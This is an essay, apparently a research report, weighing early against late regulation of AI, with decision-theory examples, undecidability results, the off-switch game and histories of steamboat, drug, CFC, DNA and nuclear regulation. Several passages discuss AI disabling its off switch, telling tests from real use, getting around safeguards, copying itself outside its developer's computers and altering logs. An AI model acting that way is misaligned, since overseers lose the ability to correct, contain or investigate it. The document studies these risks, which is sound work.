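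*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine still emits combustion gases, and regulators know how those behave. Some AI harms are also familiar, such as fraud using letters written by a model. But the article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest to manage, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI. It also warns that letting a technology spread and cleaning up later works only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

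### Trial and error when nobody may survive the error

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, industrial accidents and dangerous animals by suffering from them many times, and even the world wars left survivors who could change the rules. After an existential disaster there may be nobody left to learn, so Bostrom called the "reactive approach" of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience "unworkable". He wanted people to anticipate such threats and pay for prevention before any disaster had shown it was needed.

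One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. When one of its makers asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already made the opposing case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised "trial without error", his term for the demand that people show something to be safe before they try it. If people had to know the outcome before acting, they could never act. In Wildavsky's view, safety comes from experience, so a society that permits fewer trials has fewer mistakes to learn from and leaves more of its errors uncorrected. It also keeps its existing dangers, just as a ban on a new medicine spares patients the side effects but leaves them with the disease.

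Wildavsky's and Bostrom's arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Wildavsky was writing about mistakes that a society survives. Which argument applies to AI depends on which mistakes are likely. Bostrom's applies to human-level AI only if such a system could cause an irreversible disaster without smaller failures giving enough warning first. His example relies on an "enormous intellectual advantage" that a system about as capable as a person would not have, but a developer could run many copies of that system or use it to build a more capable successor. Bostrom's argument also assumes that foresight is possible, which Collingridge denied.

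Wildavsky's argument requires early failures to be small and their lessons to remain valid for later systems. The second requirement is more doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to a more capable one. The argument also assumes that AI would reduce existing dangers, for example by speeding up medical research. That is plausible, but it is a reason to hurry only if waiting would mean losing the benefits.

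### What it is worth to be able to undo a decision

A two-period example, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, shows how much reversibility matters. Building an AI system now yields a benefit of 5 in the first period. By the second period, everyone knows whether the system is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and worth a further 20. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it is worth 0 if its developer can withdraw it and −300 if nobody can.

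If the system can be withdrawn, building now is worth 5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 23. If it can't, the last term becomes 0.1 × (−300) and the total falls to −7. Suppose instead that the developer waits and research shows whether the system is safe without anyone building it. The developer then builds only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Waiting gives up the early benefit of 5 but avoids the risk of losing 300.

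Building first and regulating afterwards scores 23 if there is a reliable way to withdraw the system and −7 if there is not, while waiting scores 18 in both cases. Building first is therefore the better policy only if withdrawal works in more than five cases out of six.

Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability of danger is below 10%. When nobody can withdraw the system, building now gains 5 for certain and risks an extra loss of 300, so waiting is better whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5 ÷ 300, or about 1.7%. Wildavsky's point about existing dangers can be included as a larger early benefit, which raises this threshold. If the system would relieve enough suffering in the first period to be worth 30, the threshold would be 10%. Bostrom's disasters lower the threshold. With a benefit of 5 and a loss of 30,000, it falls to about 0.017%, and nobody can estimate the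 risk from a new kind of AI that precisely.

This argument assumes that the developer learns something about the system's safety by waiting. If people can find out whether the system is safe only by building it, waiting until the second period gives the developer no new information. At a 10% danger with no way to withdraw the system, building it later is worth 18 − 30 = −12, so the developer never builds it and gets 0. That is still better than the −7 from building in the first period, but the advantage of holding back falls from 25 to 7. Holding back is then the better choice only if the danger exceeds about 7.8%.

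Real research falls between these cases. If the danger is 5%, for example, building now is worth 9. Waiting is worth 19 if research settles the question, and 4 if research fails and the developer builds anyway. Waiting is therefore better if research has more than a one-in-three chance of success.

Collingridge's preference for small units suggests another option. The developer could first build a version a tenth of the size, which would yield 0.5 now and do a tenth of the damage if it proved dangerous.

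| Choice, at a 10% danger | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 23 | −7 |
| Wait, and learn whether it is safe | 18 | 18 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Build a small version first | 18.5 | 15.5 |

Building a small version first gives most of the benefit of waiting, even when developers can learn only by building. Wildavsky's trial and error is then compatible with Bostrom's caution. But the small version has to reveal the same danger as the full one, and with AI it may not, because a harmful ability may appear only in a more capable model. Developers would then learn little from a small model that behaves well, and the first informative trial would be of the full-sized model.

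### Can a program check whether another program will do harm?

The example assumes the 10% is known, but in practice someone would have to examine the system and judge how dangerous it is. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no general method for making that judgment can exist.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. If someone had a checker that was always right, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then stops if the verdict is "runs for ever" and runs for ever if the verdict is "stops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right.

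Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could always decide whether running a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. If T runs for ever, the harmful act never comes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can settle this for every T, so the supposed checker cannot exist.

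Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same result holds for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so it is not specific to harm.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that the impossibility of checking every program does not make it impossible to check a particular one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is plainly harmless, and engineers have formally verified far more complicated software. Developers could in principle build even a very capable AI so that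 it never runs arbitrary programs. The reply concedes that such a system might still be unpredictable in practice, because it could be complex and have unintended consequences.

A later result about "busy beavers", an example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose themselves, supports the reply. A busy beaver is, roughly, the simple program of a given size that does the most before it stops. No general method can identify these programs at every size, and in 2021 the five-state case was still open, with about 40 machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled it by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines ever stops, with a proof checked by computer. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. This shows that people can completely solve restricted versions of an undecidable problem.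 However, this one took a large online collaboration, and the machines are tiny compared with any AI model.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A typical network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input and then stops. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a checker could in principle try them all. The question is therefore decidable, but trying every input is infeasible in practice. A line of 40 characters at eight bits each has 2^320 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

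A less demanding method is to check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs, provided somebody can write a test that recognises them. An agent can lose this guarantee because it runs a model repeatedly, feeding results back in. This loop may never end, so a test designed for single outputs no longer covers the whole system. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee by forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

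Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the argument that restricted systems can be verified. They accept that formal verification works for tasks such as scheduling trains, but think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not operate under such limits. This is a stronger argument than the theorem itself because developers face the trade-off it describes. The restrictions that make a system easy to verify may also remove much of what makes it useful. Verification can also be slow, even for restricted systems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, surveys results showing that checking simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on the hardest cases as the networks grow. He adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to check.

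Verifying a system once may not be enough if it can change itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a checker could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the verified property will survive the system's next change to itself. He argues that a second AI supervising the first would not help, because a supervisor able to audit such a system would be just as hard to verify. The proof again covers all possible changes, but a regulator could forbid a system to modify itself or require a new check after each update. Either rule would make the system less flexible or slower to improve.

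Most of this counts against perfect tests before release, and much less against investigation afterwards. If a program does harm at some point, people who run it and watch closely enough will eventually see the harm. But however long they watch, they cannot in general conclude that it will never do harm. An investigator can therefore sometimes establish what no tester could have predicted, which is an advantage of acting late, as long as the damage is visible and limited.

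Tests don't have to be perfect either. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case a checker would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". No aircraft or medicine meets a higher standard. In the two-period example, a test that reduced the chance of danger below 1.7% would justify building the system at once, even if it could never be withdrawn. The theorem does not rule out such a test, but it doesn't show how to find one.

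### Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that advanced AI can never be fully controlled. The best people can hope for, in his view, is "safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. He combines mathematical results of the kind just described with a more philosophical argument about what control means.

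Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them. As the car's judgement improves, the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people who keep control may give foolish or malicious orders, and people who hand it over no longer have it.

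The example shows a tension between obedience and safety but does not establish the conclusion. A car that pulls over at the first safe place has obeyed the passenger and kept everyone alive. The car is not perfectly obedient or perfectly safe, but few regulators ask for perfection in either.

Yampolskiy's focus on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, also limits his conclusions. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could control simpler ones too. That is reasonable, but failure to control the hardest system is little evidence that easier ones can't be controlled. He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between, including human-level AI, to future work.

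Alfonseca extended this pessimism to human-level systems. Yuan (2021) reports that he thinks they would be equivalent to human beings, and asks whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. People plainly cannot be, yet societies manage by regulating them mostly after the fact, with police and courts. This works partly because one person can do only so much damage and cannot be copied, so the comparison is reassuring only for AI systems with similar limits.

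Several researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes think control is achievable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is deeply worried about AI, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano observes that early failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it has no solution. Tobias Baumann notes that developers, unlike employers, can choose the internal structure and goals of their agents. He puts the chance of success at about 80% after allowing for other people's doubts. Yampolskiy correctly replies that none of them offers a proof, but they do not claim certainty, and Baumann's estimate leaves about a 20% chance of failure.

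Baumann's argument has also become weaker, because developers train current models and cannot set the models' goals directly. Christiano's point has held up better, since a few years of unsuccessful work cannot show that a problem is insoluble.

*There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, an announcement of Yampolskiy's later book, gives his practical conclusion that nobody should develop AI without proof that it is controllable. This is what Wildavsky called trial without error. Taken literally, this rule would forbid most existing software. It is easier to defend for the systems Yampolskiy mainly has in mind, whose failure could be irreversible, because for them the two-period example also favours waiting even when the probability of danger is quite low.

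### The off-switch game

The ability to turn a machine off matters more when people cannot predict everything it will do. A capable machine might prevent them from turning it off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it could not finish most tasks once it was off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple model to study when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

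The machine is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the machine calculates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human knows which case is real and never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Deferring to her is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The machine does better by its own goal when it leaves the switch working, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

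In general, the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. With a faultless human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

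People make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This falls below 4, the value of acting at once, when she errs more than a third of the time. A machine acting for her benefit then has a reason to disable the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

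If a human needlessly stops good actions more than half the time, the machine has a reason to override her, even if she catches every bad one. It has no such reason if she lets every action through, because deferring to her is then worth exactly as much as acting at once. But she also provides no protection, since a machine that respects its off switch is safe only if someone notices when to use it.

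A more confident machine has less reason to defer to a human. If the machine is 98% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4, and deferring is no longer better once the human errs about 4% of the time. An overconfident machine is therefore hard to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it then becomes much less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

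The crucial assumption is that the machine's goal is to do what is good for the human, and that it treats her decision as evidence about what that is. Suppose instead that the machine values completing the action at 10, whatever the effect on anyone else. Acting at once is then worth 10, while deferring to a faultless human is worth only 8 because she will stop it 20% of the time, so the machine disables the switch. The game shows that the first goal would make a machine easier to correct, but not how to give a trained model that goal or check that it has it. Only experiments on real models can show how they respond to being stopped.

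The model is also limited to a single decision, in which the human's choice is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original's assumptions about the machine's beliefs and human error are typically unrealistic, and extends the model to allow any beliefs and any pattern of error.

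AI researchers call a machine that lets people switch it off "corrigible", the word Collingridge used for decisions that are easy to reverse. Collingridge was thinking of technologies that become hard to change because people come to depend on them. A capable AI agent might also act to prevent changes to itself. How likely it is to do so depends partly on its training, so a regulator that plans to withdraw dangerous systems after they are built relies partly on choices the developer has already made.

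## How earlier technologies were regulated

Older technologies are an imperfect guide to regulating AI agents, which might interfere with their own inspection in a way that a steam boiler cannot. The history of those technologies still shows how long societies take to notice a harm, find its cause and agree on a rule. Governments regulated steamboat boilers, medicines and CFCs mainly after they were in wide use, but regulated recombinant DNA and civil nuclear power largely in advance.

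### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat boiler explosions led to the first federal safety regulation in the United States. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, Congress considered a bill but did not pass it. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and other western states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these state laws had almost no effect because each applied only to travel within one state.

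At first nobody knew why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They finished their experiments in 1836, but the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it.

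In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. The law required two inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should check, and their only income was the $5 that the owner paid for each inspection. It also treated an explosion as evidence that the owner had been negligent. The proposal to make AI developers prove that they took reasonable care is similar. Few victims sued, partly because most owners could not have paid. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no significant effect on explosions.

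A second law followed in August 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, links it to seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in eight months, although Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only 238 explosion deaths on the western rivers in that whole year. The government now paid inspectors, who had to fill each boiler with water every year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case to prevent the crew from tampering with it, and introduced licences for engineers and pilots. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to passenger boats that did not comply.

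Steamboat explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, and deaths from 238 to 10. Deaths exceeded 100 in three of the next seven years, but people were travelling much more. Langlois and colleagues estimate that, from 1853 to 1860, the rate of explosions per mile travelled was little more than a third of what the earlier trend would have produced. They could not rule out other causes, but the result is good evidence that the law worked.

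Steamboat boilers were already becoming safer before the government regulated them. Boatbuilders had introduced better gauges and a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, which is when most explosions happened. This supports Wildavsky's view that people make things safer through experience. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research on boilers may have improved safety more than the rules did.

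### Medicines

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical normally used as antifreeze. It tested the mixture for taste, appearance and smell, and began shipping it in September as Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of them three days later. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the elixir. They searched thousands of order slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him.

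Searchers recovered 234 of the 240 gallons of Massengill's elixir in 1937, and the rest killed more than 100 people. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* estimates that the operation saved as many as 4,000 lives, roughly the number who would have died if the recovered elixir had killed at the same rate as the rest. But even a quick recall depends on existing law, and the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal basis for acting.

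A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 Act. After the deaths, Congress passed the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

That requirement helped to keep thalidomide off the American market. The drug, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the company had supplied too little evidence of safety. However, the company had already given it to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links 17 births of deformed infants in the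 United States to the drug. These injuries happened before the product went on sale, as would harm from an accident during an AI developer's own tests.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news of its harm broke, and might eventually have approved it. If so, requiring approval before sale protected Americans mainly by delaying the drug until doctors in other countries had noticed the harm to their own patients.

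In October 1962 Congress strengthened drug law by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Companies also had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives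 and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), which was written partly from first-hand experience of the phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reports that industry officials followed Rowland to his talks and asked hostile questions.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when several American companies were already selling alternatives. Most of Europe kept using them. In 1981 instruments in Antarctica recorded a fall in ozone of about 20%, but the scientists there did not publish the results or check them with other stations. The British Antarctic Survey warned of the loss in May 1985. Hobson, a physicist, notes that an alliance of 500 American companies supported international rules in September 1986, after 12 years of opposition. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal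 Protocol.

Governments took 13 years to turn the warning about CFCs into a treaty, but they still acted before scientists had settled how much damage the chemicals were doing. By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the substances that the treaty controls, but the atmosphere responds much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, but not until about 2066 over Antarctica (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025).

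The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of success because weather also affects it. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributes this to unusually strong polar winds. Without the fall in CFCs and similar chemicals since 2000, it could have been one to two million square miles larger.

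The treaty also has a gap, because it lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as ingredients in other chemicals. This exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that, with the added effect of space debris, the delay could reach a decade.

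### Recombinant DNA and nuclear power

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended that most of the work resume under safeguards matched to the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, set rules for the scientists it paid. The rules required riskier experiments to be done in secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

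Nobody had suffered any known harm, and the agency relaxed its rules over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. The absence of accidents could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never great, but the case shows that a pause is possible. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, many depended on the same funder, and the scientists were asked to give up only certain experiments for a limited time. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked competing companies to suspend their main business. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses biotechnology and nuclear weapons as precedents for AI and argues that self-policing by experts is never enough.

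Civil nuclear power was also regulated from the start. American companies could build reactors from 1954, but only with a federal licence, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped their liability for an accident. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. Regulators then demanded better training, clearer control rooms and stronger emergency plans. Licensing had not revealed these weaknesses, so the industry had to learn about them from an accident. It was able to do so because the reactor's containment had limited the damage.

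Rules set in advance can also become a formality. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on how officials and companies in Japan followed procedures but overlooked uncomfortable evidence about safety before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

| Technology | Harm or warning | Main rules | Delay | Could anyone halt the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Repeated explosions; first bill in Congress in 1824 | Weak law in 1838, effective law in 1852 | 14 and 28 years | Yes, by keeping unsafe boats out of service |
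| Medicines | Elixir deaths in 1937; thalidomide births, widely known by 1962 | Proof of safety in 1938, proof of efficacy in 1962 | Less than a year after each disaster became widely known | Mostly, by recovering the stock |
| CFCs | Scientific warning in 1974; ozone hole reported in 1985 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | 13 years from the warning | Production, yes; gases already in the air, no |
| Recombinant DNA | Feared escape of altered bacteria, 1974 | Pause in 1974, rules in 1976 | 2 years, with a pause in between | Untested, as no known harm occurred |
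| Civil nuclear power | Feared reactor accident; Three Mile Island in 1979 | Licensing from 1954, reforms after 1979 | None for licensing | Yes at Three Mile Island, though radiation that escapes cannot be recalled |

The length of the delays depends on where one starts counting. Congress acted within nine months of the elixir deaths, but it had been considering the bill for five years, and the law the bill replaced was widely recognised as obsolete by the 1930s.

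### What made late regulation work

Boiler explosions were easy to notice because they killed people in front of witnesses, usually at a dock. They also kept happening, so Congress could try again when its first law failed. The elixir's victims fell ill within weeks of taking the same product, and nine deaths in one city were enough for doctors to suspect it. In both cases the harm was terrible for the victims but small relative to the country that had to respond.

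But governments don't always need visible harm to regulate a technology. Nobody could see the ozone layer thinning, and Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that public alarm was modest. In an American poll a few months after the Montreal Protocol, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. Governments could still act because scientists could measure the damage, few companies made CFCs, and affordable substitutes existed.

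Regulators also needed to know enough about the cause to act on it, but they did not need a full explanation. The water-pressure test of 1852 identified weak boilers even if the inspector did not understand the physics of steam. This is encouraging for AI, where full explanations are also lacking. But the test worked because a boiler responds to pressure the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so a similar test of their behaviour may miss the fault it is meant to find.

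Finally, regulators had to be able to reach the product wherever it went. State steamboat laws failed because the boats crossed state borders, but the federal law covered the whole river system. The elixir reached 15 states, but it was a fixed quantity of liquid, so every bottle that inspectors recovered reduced the danger. CFCs spread around the world and nobody could retrieve them, so the damage continued even after countries had cut production.

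### What early regulation cost

Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly. That small effort would have prevented more than 100 deaths. Proving that a drug is effective takes far longer and costs far more. The best-known estimate of what prior regulation can cost comes from a study of the 1962 law, which required such proof.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using a model based on the size of the drug market before the 1962 US drug amendments, he predicted that about 41 a year would have appeared without them. He attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments and concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding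 useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, not counting the amendments' effects on drug safety.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object that Peltzman's method attributes every unexplained change to the law. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious even without the law, researchers may have exhausted the easier discoveries, and scientific advances made safety testing more expensive. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, though Peltzman's model explains that fall by changes in the market.

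A comparison with Britain supports part of Peltzman's case. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only about half as many. Thalidomide harmed children in Britain too, and a shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries, so neither fully explains why the United States fell behind. The law probably caused much, but not all, of the decline.

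Delayed approval can also push people towards worse alternatives. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He adds that many people waiting for an approved medicine use potentially unsafe treatments that the FDA does not control. Strict approval rules for hosted AI models could similarly lead some users to choose open-weight models, which are harder to supervise.

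Supporters of nuclear power argue that strict licensing made reactors slower and more expensive to build, so utilities burned more coal, whose smoke kills people even when plants run normally. The argument is plausible, but how large the effect was is uncertain. American utilities had already cancelled many reactor orders before Three Mile Island, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. A serious accident under looser rules might also have ended public support for nuclear power sooner.

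### How far the comparison with AI holds

CFC manufacturers fought restrictions for 12 years, and Massengill's owner denied any responsibility for the elixir deaths. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest AI models. But people in an industry rarely all agree. Western steamboat owners supported reform in 1852, the biologists proposed a pause in their own research, and some AI developers now call for a coordinated slowdown.

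Industry support for regulation can come with conditions. Western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and at their urging Congress dropped the 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Dropping the rule did little harm at the time, because the new inspections worked and victims had rarely sued under it. A similar bargain over AI could do more harm, because the largest developers can pay substantial damages and new tests may be less reliable than the boiler test.

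The best precedent depends on the stage of AI development. Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a system like nuclear governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and relies on physical assets that officials can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may be a better precedent for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. Training a frontier model fits the first description because it needs many chips, but the model fits the second once its weights are public. A government that relies on monitoring data centres therefore has to act before the weights are released.

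The greatest difference from boilers and medicines is that people can easily copy AI models, and a capable agent may be able to copy itself. Recovering 98% of the elixir prevented nearly all the remaining deaths, but recovering the same share of a dangerous open-weight model's copies would achieve little, because anyone with a remaining copy could make more. Bacteria also reproduce, which is one reason biologists wanted safeguards in place before an escape rather than a plan for cleaning up afterwards. Their weakened strains suggest that AI developers should limit a system's ability to keep running outside its intended setting. It is less clear how to do this for a model that runs on ordinary rented computers.

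An AI agent might also try to get around a safeguard if it treats the restriction as an obstacle to its task. The locked valve of 1852 only had to protect boilers from impatient crews. *Catastrophic Liability* warns that AI systems used inside a company could establish themselves outside its computers without regulators knowing.

Investigators of the elixir deaths also had to deal with people hiding the facts. One doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his patients had died, when four had. The inspector asked around town, heard about a dead mill worker and found a bottle of the elixir on the man's grave, with the doctor's label still legible. An AI agent could hide the facts itself, because much of the evidence about it consists of digital logs, which it could alter if it had access to them. Investigators would then need copies that the agent cannot reach, and someone must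 have arranged for those before the incident.

### The limits of historical comparison

Five cases are too few to show which feature made the difference. Boilers, for example, were visible, local and easy to test, so their history cannot show whether late regulation would have worked with only two of those advantages. The choice of cases also affects the result. Adding asbestos and leaded petrol would make late regulation look worse, because companies sold both for decades after the first warnings. Including technologies that people feared but that proved harmless without rules would make early regulation look less necessary. Historians write about those technologies less often.

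Regulation also depends on the politics of its time. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that states adopted the nuclear weapons controls they were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones available. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for chemical ingredients is another example. A rule that worked may therefore have depended on a political opportunity that will not recur, and even the best rule on offer may have failed.

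Above all, nobody can study a case in which the harm ended the society that would have recorded it. People looking back will always find that their own society survived, whether the risk was 20% or close to zero. Even without this problem, five survivals would be weak evidence. If each of five technologies independently had a 20% chance of destroying its society, all five would still turn out safely about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). History therefore cannot show that late regulation is safe for a technology that could cause Bostrom's irreversible disasters.

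The record includes smaller disasters and near misses, and the outcome of some depended heavily on luck. If Massengill had chosen a different name for its medicine, the FDA could not have seized it, and thousands of people might have died instead of about 100.

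## Experiments on finding and repairing faults in trained models

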